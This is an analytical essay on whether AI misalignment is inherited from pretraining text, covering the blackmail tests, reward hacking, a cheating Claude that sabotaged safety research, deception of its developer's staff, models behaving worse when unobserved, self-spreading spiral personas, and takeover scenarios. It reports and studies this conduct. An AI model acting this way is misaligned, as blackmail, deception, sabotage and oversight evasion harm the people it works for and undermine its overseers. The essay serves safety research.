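A base model that writes a threat in a thriller is imitating what characters in thrillers do. This requires neither a loophole in the objective nor an unfamiliar situation. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat's objective favored going in circles whatever anyone had demonstrated. In CoinRun, the agent's habit of running to the right did no harm until the researchers moved the coin.

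This suggests a test that changes only how the people and machines in the pretraining text behave, while keeping the objective and the range of training situations the same. If the model's conduct changes accordingly, the text is a source of that conduct. Tice and colleagues came close to running this test.

The argument fits base models best. An assistant that reads a company's email and sends a threat is acting in a role that post-training gave it, with a name and tools, rather than continuing a thriller from its pretraining data. The thriller can influence the assistant's behavior only if the model treats its situation as similar to the story's, which is a kind of generalization.

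### Was text prediction the wrong objective?

The simplest reply is that developers wanted a helpful product rather than a text predictor, so the model did well on the wrong objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives next-word prediction as an example of this mismatch, because it only partly aligns with the goal of giving people accurate and helpful information.

*TruthfulQA* supports this reply. Larger models, which are generally better at predicting text, gave more false answers. If getting better at the training objective makes a system worse at what people want from it, the objective is a plausible cause of the problem.

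But developers also have a purpose for pretraining itself. They want a network that has learned a great deal about language and the world, and accurately predicting what liars write is part of that. Log-loss suits this purpose well. Whether it was the wrong objective therefore depends on whether one judges it by the purpose of pretraining or of the finished product.

Calling text prediction the wrong objective also explains too little. The mismatch between prediction and helpfulness can't explain why two models with the same objective can behave differently when their corpora differ. Similarly, if good feedback is defined so strictly that one bad passage among trillions of tokens makes it bad, every failure of a language model becomes a specification failure, and the label no longer helps anyone find the cause.

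### Is pretraining only a starting bias?

Mallen and Shlegeris's model suggests a better objection. Rewards often fit several goals equally well, so something else has to determine which one a system learns. In CoinRun, some feature of the network or its training must have made "run to the right" easier to learn than "get the coin". In a language model, pretraining can make one goal easier to learn than another. Inheritance would then help determine how a model misgeneralizes, rather than being an alternative to misgeneralization.

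Goal misgeneralization is probably the best description of many failures in finished assistants, but it doesn't cover all of them. As Shah and colleagues define it, it appears only in new situations, while an inherited fault can be present throughout training. For example, if a model gets the same reward whether or not it makes excuses, it may keep making them during training and afterward.

Pretraining also differs from other biases in a practical way, because developers can edit a corpus but can't easily change a network's preference for simple solutions.

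### Is it just bad data?

A classifier trained on photographs of wolves labeled as dogs will learn to classify wolves as dogs. Explaining this error doesn't require a new theory of misalignment, and the same might seem true when a model learns to threaten people from its pretraining corpus.

The comparison works well for copied falsehoods. The claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck is wrong wherever it appears, like the label on the wolf. A novel about a murderous computer contains no such error. A good predictor should be able to continue the novel, and training on it does harm only if the model later behaves like the computer.

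Checking passages one at a time may also miss the problem. According to Qureshi, fine-tuning can change a model's idea of its own character even when every example looks harmless, because the model combines small clues with what it knows from pretraining. In such a case there is no single faulty example to remove, as there was with the mislabeled wolf.

Documents about badly behaved AI sometimes improved the models that Tice and colleagues trained, whereas adding more mislabeled wolves to a classifier's training data would be very unlikely to improve it. This result distinguishes inheritance from ordinary labeling errors, but it also counts against any simple theory in which models copy whatever they read.

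### Four cases

The table applies each classification to four kinds of failure. The last column treats inheritance as a separate source.

| Failure | Outer or inner alignment | Specification or generalization | Behavioral selection model | Inheritance as a separate source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a popular superstition | Outer | Misspecification | Prior | Inheritance |
| An assistant blackmails someone in a story-like test | Inner, in Hubinger's broad sense | Misgeneralization, if training taught it a suitable goal | Prior, with little selection against it | Inheritance, with a gap in safety training |
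| A coding agent cheats because cheating earns reward | Outer | Specification gaming | Selection | Specification gaming |
| Rewarded cheating brings out a villainous character | Outer for the cheating, inner for the malice | Both | Selection for the cheating, prior for the malice | Specification gaming and inheritance |

The coding agent is the case people agree on most, but two things complicate it. If the agent moves from exploiting weak tests to editing the record of its own reward, it is tampering with its reward, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says can be seen as a kind of misgeneralization. Hubinger has also changed how he describes outer alignment. In his essay it means overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, so a cheat that a person can easily spot in a transcript would hardly count as an outer alignment problem.

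When a model repeats a superstition about mirrors, its answer accurately reflects how people talk about them. This is a failure of outer alignment only if the developers wanted true answers. In that case the training objective was misspecified, but calling this "gaming" is misleading, because the model hasn't found a clever way to score well that its designers overlooked.

The classifications differ most on the blackmail case. If Claude had learned a goal in safety training that worked in chats but failed in email, the blackmail was ordinary misgeneralization. If safety training had taught it nothing that applied to email, there was no trained goal to misgeneralize, and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

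One of Anthropic's experiments supports the first reading. Kutasov and colleagues took chat tasks used to train Claude to be harmless, added descriptions of software tools, and made the instructions more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them. Training on these tasks still substantially reduced misconduct in tests like the blackmail scenario. This approach resembles the remedy for CoinRun.

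But the experiment is about why good conduct failed to carry over. It doesn't explain why the model turned to blackmail, when without guidance it might just as well have asked for help or ignored the affair. In the earlier formula for the blackmail rate, (1 − c) · m, generalization-based classifications mainly concern c, the share of situations in which safety training takes effect, while inheritance concerns m, how badly the model behaves when it doesn't. Blackmail requires both a gap in safety training's effect and a bad fallback, so neither is the sole cause.

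### When reward and text work together

The villainous character raises the same difficulty. Suppose developers could train four versions of a model, one for each combination of a corpus with or without villains and a reward with or without a flaw. This table gives invented rates at which each version does something malicious.

| | Sound reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus without villains | 1% | 5% |
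| Corpus with villains | 2% | 40% |

Starting from the worst version, fixing the reward lowers the rate by 38 points, and removing the villains from the corpus lowers it by 35. These reductions add up to 73 points, although the worst version is only 39 points above the best. A researcher who studied only the reward or only the corpus could therefore have good experimental evidence for attributing nearly all of the malice to that one factor.

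If the effects of the reward and the corpus simply added up, the worst version would misbehave 6% of the time, with four percentage points due to the reward and one to the corpus. It actually misbehaves 40% of the time, so most of the misbehavior comes from the combination, and there is no natural way to divide that part between the two causes.

Most experiments fill in only part of such a table. Tice and colleagues changed the text but didn't use reinforcement learning. Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 changed the later training instead. Hu and colleagues came closer to filling in the whole table by varying the text and then encouraging all the models to cheat. Their results suggest that text and reward can strengthen each other's effects.

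Researchers can sometimes separate the causes one trait at a time. In an experiment Hubinger describes in his essay, he and his colleagues used synthetic documents to teach a model about an imaginary type of AI, a reward model sycophant, which panders to the automated graders used in training. The documents listed several of its behaviors. The researchers then trained the model on only some of these behaviors, and it started showing the others too. The training can explain the behaviors it targeted, but the others must have come from the model's idea of what such an AI is like.

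This worked because the researchers had written the documents and knew which traits they linked. Nobody has a list of the traits linked across the whole web. Looking inside a network doesn't automatically solve the problem. A malicious persona that is active while a model cheats could be causing the cheating, or the cheating could have brought it out. *From Personas to Intentions: Towards a Science of Motivations* criticizes most existing persona methods for relying on descriptions of behavior in familiar conditions, or on ad hoc exploration, instead of looking for evidence that would distinguish one motive from another.

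### What a separate category would predict

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to "radically different outcomes" in deployment, so it is important to know the motive behind the behavior. An assistant might accept correction because it wants to be helpful, because it wants reward, or because it is playing a patient villain. A separate category for inheritance is useful if it helps developers work out which motive an assistant has, when that motive will affect its behavior, and how to change it.

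Reinforcement learning should favor motives that go along with high reward, such as wanting to pass tests or please graders. Traits inherited from pretraining don't have to earn reward, so Gemini's panic and o3's story about its laptop are good candidates for inheritance. A trait that helps earn reward is much harder to trace, since a drive to win could come from reward, from ambitious people in the pretraining data, or from both.

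Inheritance could also determine which goal an AI ends up with when different goals lead to similar reward. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well in training, so that developers will deploy it. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would then earn about the same reward as one whose goal is to preserve its favorite poems. Something other than reward would have to determine which goal the AI developed, and its pretraining data is an obvious possibility.

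The two explanations also differ on timing. An inherited disposition should be present in the base model, at least in some contexts, before the model receives any reward. Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning, and they think enough selection would eventually outweigh the pretraining prior. Suppose an inherited motive starts out 1,000 times as likely as a competing one, and each round of training shifts the odds by 1% in favor of the competitor. The two become equally likely after about 700 rounds. If training rewards both equally, the inherited motive stays 1,000 times as likely.

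Training can't reward a behavior that the model never tries, even if that behavior would earn more. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without discovering some of the cheats that would earn more reward. In those cases a model stays closer to what it learned in pretraining, which may be a good thing.

Hubinger expects inherited personas to change as models improve, rather than simply fade. He imagines four that a model could play: an aligned and a misaligned AI character from fiction, both with less than human ability, and the model's best guesses at how a real aligned and a real misaligned superintelligence would behave. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so reinforcement learning favors the fictional characters. As the model gets better at prediction, it plays a superintelligence better, and training starts to favor the superintelligent personas instead.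 If he is right, a model could behave less like a science-fiction AI and still rely on personas. The essay offers no experiment that tests this prediction about future models.

Treating inheritance from pretraining as a third source of misalignment has been most useful for finding remedies. It implies that training on text about well-behaved AI should improve an assistant, which turned out to be correct. It also implies that text about badly behaved AI should make an assistant worse, but this held only when Tice and colleagues added the text late in training.

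Inheritance makes more sense as a contributing cause than as a category that excludes the other two, because the remedies overlap. Developers can use rewards to suppress an inherited habit, and they can use better training text to make a model less likely to misgeneralize. But a developer who recognizes only the two standard causes would respond to a model's blackmail by fixing the reward or adding more training situations. Anthropic also considered what Claude had learned in pretraining to expect of an AI, which gave it a reason to try training on stories.

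## How inherited dispositions change the catastrophe scenarios

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity doesn't depend on what a system has read. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restates it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of powerful AI, and traces it back at least 20 years. It rests on three premises:

1. Training gives a capable AI system some goal that its developers didn't intend.
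2. More power helps with almost any goal, so the system tries to gain power.
3. People would stop the system if they knew its goal, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

Amodei explains the second premise by describing how developers train agents. They give a model many kinds of tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model might learn to seek power for its own sake, or it might learn a way of reasoning that leads it to gain power whatever the task. It would then do the same in the real world, treating it as another task.

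He thinks people who find this argument conclusive trust a tidy theory too much. The argument assumes that a model pursues only one narrow goal, but the models Anthropic studies have a wide range of humanlike motives from pretraining.

### What a persona does to the premises

Personas make it easier to satisfy the first premise of the classic catastrophe story, that the AI has a bad goal. In that story, training has to create the goal. But the pretraining corpus already contains a huge number of characters with goals of their own, so post-training only has to give too much weight to one of the bad characters.

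The second premise changes the most. Power would help a baker sell more bread, but bakers rarely try to take over the government, and a model playing a baker probably won't either. The premise therefore fails for most characters in the corpus, though it needs no argument for the few who want power for its own sake. Amodei compares these few to people who enjoy the idea of being "evil masterminds" more than what evil masterminds are trying to achieve.

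Catastrophe scenarios based on inherited dispositions don't require the model to conceal its intentions during testing. Some characters are openly hostile, as Bing's chatbot was. Others have nothing to hide during testing because they are sincerely helpful until their situation changes. A developer who searched such a model for a concealed plan would find none, yet its good test results would be as misleading as a schemer's. A persona can also conceal its intentions, since fiction includes many traitors who wait for the right moment to act.

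Amodei replaces the classic argument with a more modest one. He argues that models develop many strange behaviors for many reasons. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to carry out longer tasks, and some of those will be destructive. He doesn't think anyone has to predict which ones. He notes that most people follow the values they grew up with, but a few do severe harm because of how their brains work, mistreatment, grievances or bad incentives, and an AI could be a much more powerful version of such a person.

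This argument is harder to refute, partly because it makes fewer predictions. Amodei doesn't estimate how many strange behaviors would be both coherent and destructive, and the two traits may not often occur together. A paranoid or unstable character could easily be destructive, but people in that state seldom carry out long plans, and training a model on long tasks should remove traits that disrupt those tasks. The most dangerous character is therefore probably one whose fault doesn't interfere with its work.

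### Four ways it could happen

The simplest scenario starts with an ambitious character. Developers reward a model for winning, some of the winning answers are ruthless, and post-training gives more weight to characters who would have written them. The company then gives the model access to email, code and money. The character uses each job to gain a little more influence and treats anyone who could stop it as a rival.

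Resentment could work similarly. A network trained on text about how people feel about forced labor may predict that the Assistant would hold a grudge against its developer. Amodei reports a related experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil. Claude then deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees because it believed it should work against evil people.

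In another scenario, the model behaves well until a crisis at work resembles the turning point of a thriller. The model then gives more weight to the rebel persona and takes a hostile step. That step becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which makes another hostile step more likely. In Branwen's story about Clippy, a reward also drives this loop, whereas a pure predictor would rarely enter it without a suggestive opening. Amodei adds the case of a model that concludes it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. The Claude models that broke into real systems while insisting they were in a simulation made a milder mistake of this kind, although their later training is a more likely source than pretraining.

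The Assistant character could also start out kind and sincere, then turn bad as people give it more responsibility. Many stories about people who gain power end in corruption, so the network may predict the same for the Assistant and write it that way. Unlike in the Waluigi effect, the early kindness would be real, so an early inspection would find nothing wrong. The risk depends on how often trusted helpers in the pretraining data turn bad as they gain power, and on whether the network applies that pattern to the Assistant.

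The character may not notice that it has changed. Amodei suggests that a model could take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals and have driven species to extinction, while still thinking of itself as good.

In the last scenario, a company employs a million people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to join a coup. About 1,000 of them are willing, and the other 999,000 can stop them. If the company replaces all its employees with a million copies of one character that has the same chance of being willing, the expected number of plotters is still 1,000, but either all of the copies are willing or none are.

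Amodei makes a similar point about using AI systems to keep each other in check. Companies train their models in similar ways and may end up building on very few base models, so their models may share faults. If five companies' models each had a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault, the chance that all five had it would be one in a quadrillion if the faults were independent, but close to one in 1,000 if a single cause produced them all.

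This example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because copies with the same character still work in different contexts. If the fault appears only after a trigger that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, about 1,000 copies misbehave at any time, as in the human company. But all the copies would misbehave at once if they all encountered the trigger together, for example in a major news story.

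The copies might also influence each other. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas can spread among AI agents that exchange messages. Some did, but harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The paper calls the risk "real but currently limited".

### Characters that want to cause harm

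In the classic story, the AI is indifferent to people and kills them because they are in its way. It gains nothing from their pain. Some characters in the pretraining corpus enjoy hurting others, and a model that inherited this disposition could cause a worse outcome.

The main concern in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* is that a powerful AI could be sadistic or spiteful. The center works on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. It points out that people with these traits have caused great suffering when they held power, and argues that such an AI could be "significantly worse than destruction of all value".

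The center also thinks developers can influence personas when they can't train the right behavior directly. For example, it may be impossible to design training tasks that no model can cheat on, but developers may still be able to stop a model that cheats from becoming malicious in general. Inoculation prompting is meant to do this.

The center acknowledges that this approach could fail. If an AI were a perfectly rational maximizer, its goal and beliefs would determine everything it did, so its personality would make no difference. Enough training might also make a model seek power regardless of the persona it started with, or a superintelligence might have a persona that people can't understand.

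The center makes a stronger case that a cruel AI would be very bad than that one is likely. Developers penalize cruelty in training, so a cruel character can survive only by hiding or staying dormant, while an indifferent one can survive just by doing its job. But emergent misalignment shows that developers can bring out a malicious character by accident, and an outcome this bad could be worth preventing even if it is improbable.

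### Grok and the spiral personas

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself MechaHitler. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks xAI probably didn't intend this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who cite *The Guardian*, attribute the behavior to content written by users. If they are right, the posts Grok was reading drew out a character the network could already play. That wouldn't explain why Grok took on that character so easily, which could depend on its instructions or post-training.

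A small amount of harmless fine-tuning data can select such a character. Qureshi reports that Owain Evans and his team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler, such as a favorite composer, each of which also fits many other people. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and talked about expanding Germany's territory. The team had kept politics out of the fine-tuning data, so the model must have learned these views in pretraining.

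In spring 2025, many ChatGPT users began reporting that they had "awakened" their chatbot. These chatbots wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and encouraged users to bring out more personas like them. Adele Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Users posted manifestos and "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chat. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. Many of the manifestos were openly intended for the training data of future models.

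The timing suggests that changes to the product set this off. Lopez found almost nothing like it before January 2025 and a sudden rise in early April. Most cases started with GPT-4o, which was almost a year old by then. Lopez mainly suspects an update on March 27, and thinks a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats may have contributed. The rise started weeks before OpenAI released the overly flattering version that many people blamed, which came out in late April. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, though it brought the model back within days after users campaigned for it.

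The product changes don't explain why the personas talked about spirals. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay about the same cases, suggested that the training data and the reward combined to cause this. The data contains a lot of vaguely spiritual writing, which some people find extremely engaging, so a model trained for engagement or approval would soon learn to produce it for them.

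Other models also associate such themes with spreading a message. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had language models write self-spreading messages, most of them brought up consciousness, resonance and science fiction, whatever the message was about. These models could have learned the association from the 2025 posts. But Claude 4, released in May 2025, already drifted into similar themes when it talked to itself, and it was probably trained too early to have learned them from those posts.

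Lopez thinks most of the personas were not malicious and spread without any plan, though many harmed their users by encouraging false beliefs. One commenter objected to calling them parasites, arguing that someone who posts on a chatbot's behalf because they believe it is a suffering mind is a misguided altruist. The commenter compared ignoring this belief to describing Christianity as a text that infects people. Lopez replied that a persona can be parasitic even if the user has good motives.

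*Persona Parasitology* argues that what spreads is a pattern of text, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A sincerely kind persona could therefore help spread a pattern that harms people. If so, developers would need to check more than whether a model's character is kind. The essay predicted that the pattern would keep adapting, but Papadopoulos and colleagues found that several attempts to spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had not been very successful.

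Later models might still pick up the personas from the posts, as *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) warns. It cites an eye disease that researchers invented and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later presented the disease as real. But repeating a false fact is much easier than taking on a personality, so this example only weakly supports the warning.

Both cases caused far less harm than a catastrophe would, but they show that a widely used chatbot can take on a character that its developer apparently never planned, and that some users will work hard to keep such a character going.

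### How much human limits would help

Dangerous characters that come from human text should be less alien than a paperclip maximizer. Most people want a limited amount of anything, and even ambitious people usually have some scruples. The characters' motives should also be familiar, so developers might be able to reassure a resentful character or bargain with it. For example, Lopez suggests offering the spiral personas their own computing time so that they don't need to recruit users.

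Evil personas inherited from pretraining data can also be easy to recognize. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes those in earlier experiments as closer to cartoon villains than to realistic malicious agents. In one example, a misaligned GPT-4o responds to someone's marriage problems by recommending a hitman.

The same paper shows that a malicious character can be less obvious. It describes a small model deliberately trained to be malicious. The model's reply about an unhappy marriage sounded sympathetic, asking what felt suffocating and whether there was any reason to stay. A monitoring system could easily miss the malice in a reply like this.

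Asking a model about its character doesn't reliably reveal misalignment either. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice identified themselves as misaligned. Models fine-tuned on harmful security or legal data were among the most misaligned in the study, but they consistently identified themselves as aligned.

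Tests can also miss bad dispositions. A model trained on poisoned seafood recipes turned malicious at any mention of the sea, and nobody would have thought to test for that. Some models also recognize when they are being tested. Amodei reports that one model behaved worse when Anthropic altered its internal state to make it believe nobody was evaluating it.

The greatest problem is that a model can keep a human motive without human limits. A spiteful clerk can do only so much damage, but a model playing that clerk can gain skills through reinforcement learning that no clerk has. Age also limits ambitious people, as does their need for allies, who may refuse to help. Copies of a model don't age and can cooperate with each other.

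Some early evidence suggests that ability matters in this way. Evans told Qureshi that researchers don't yet understand how misalignment changes as models improve, but that misaligned models do more damage when they are more capable. For example, Anthropic trained a Claude model to cheat on coding tasks, and when researchers had it help with real safety research, it made a credible attempt to sabotage the work. A weaker model with the same character would have struggled to do that.

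### Sudden or gradual progress

Persona-based scenarios also depend on what a future model will have read about AI. If the first superintelligence arrives suddenly, its training data will contain no records of systems nearly as capable. Its expectations of how a superintelligence behaves could come only from fiction and speculation like the classic story. If progress is gradual, the data will also contain a long record of how real, only slightly weaker systems behaved.

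A toy calculation shows how much the gap between existing AI systems and a new one could matter. Suppose a network's predictions about the new system are based on fiction about superintelligence, with a weight of 1, and the record of real systems, with a weight of 8 that halves for each generation between those systems and the new one. If the new system is one generation ahead, the record has a weight of 4 and accounts for 80% of the prediction. If it is five generations ahead, the record has a weight of 0.25 and accounts for 20%.

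Gradual progress helps only if the record of AI behavior is good, and the real record includes Bing's threats, Grok's posts and many articles about AI blackmail. Even a perfect record might not be enough. In the classic story, a dangerous AI behaves well while it is weak, so good behavior by weak systems doesn't distinguish a trustworthy AI from a dangerous one. A network trained on both that story and a perfect record could still predict that a superintelligence would turn on people. Records of systems that could have done serious harm undetected, but didn't, would be better evidence against that prediction.

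Developers can add documents about well-behaved AI of any ability to the training data, but fast progress gives them less time to find out whether those documents work on more capable models.

The speed of progress also affects how useful today's research will be. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes persona research as "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble current ones. Gradual progress makes that bet safer, though it could still fail if reinforcement learning slowly replaces inherited characters with something else. A sudden jump through a new training method could make both the personas and the research on them irrelevant, and the classic catastrophe scenario could then occur without any influence from fiction in the training data.
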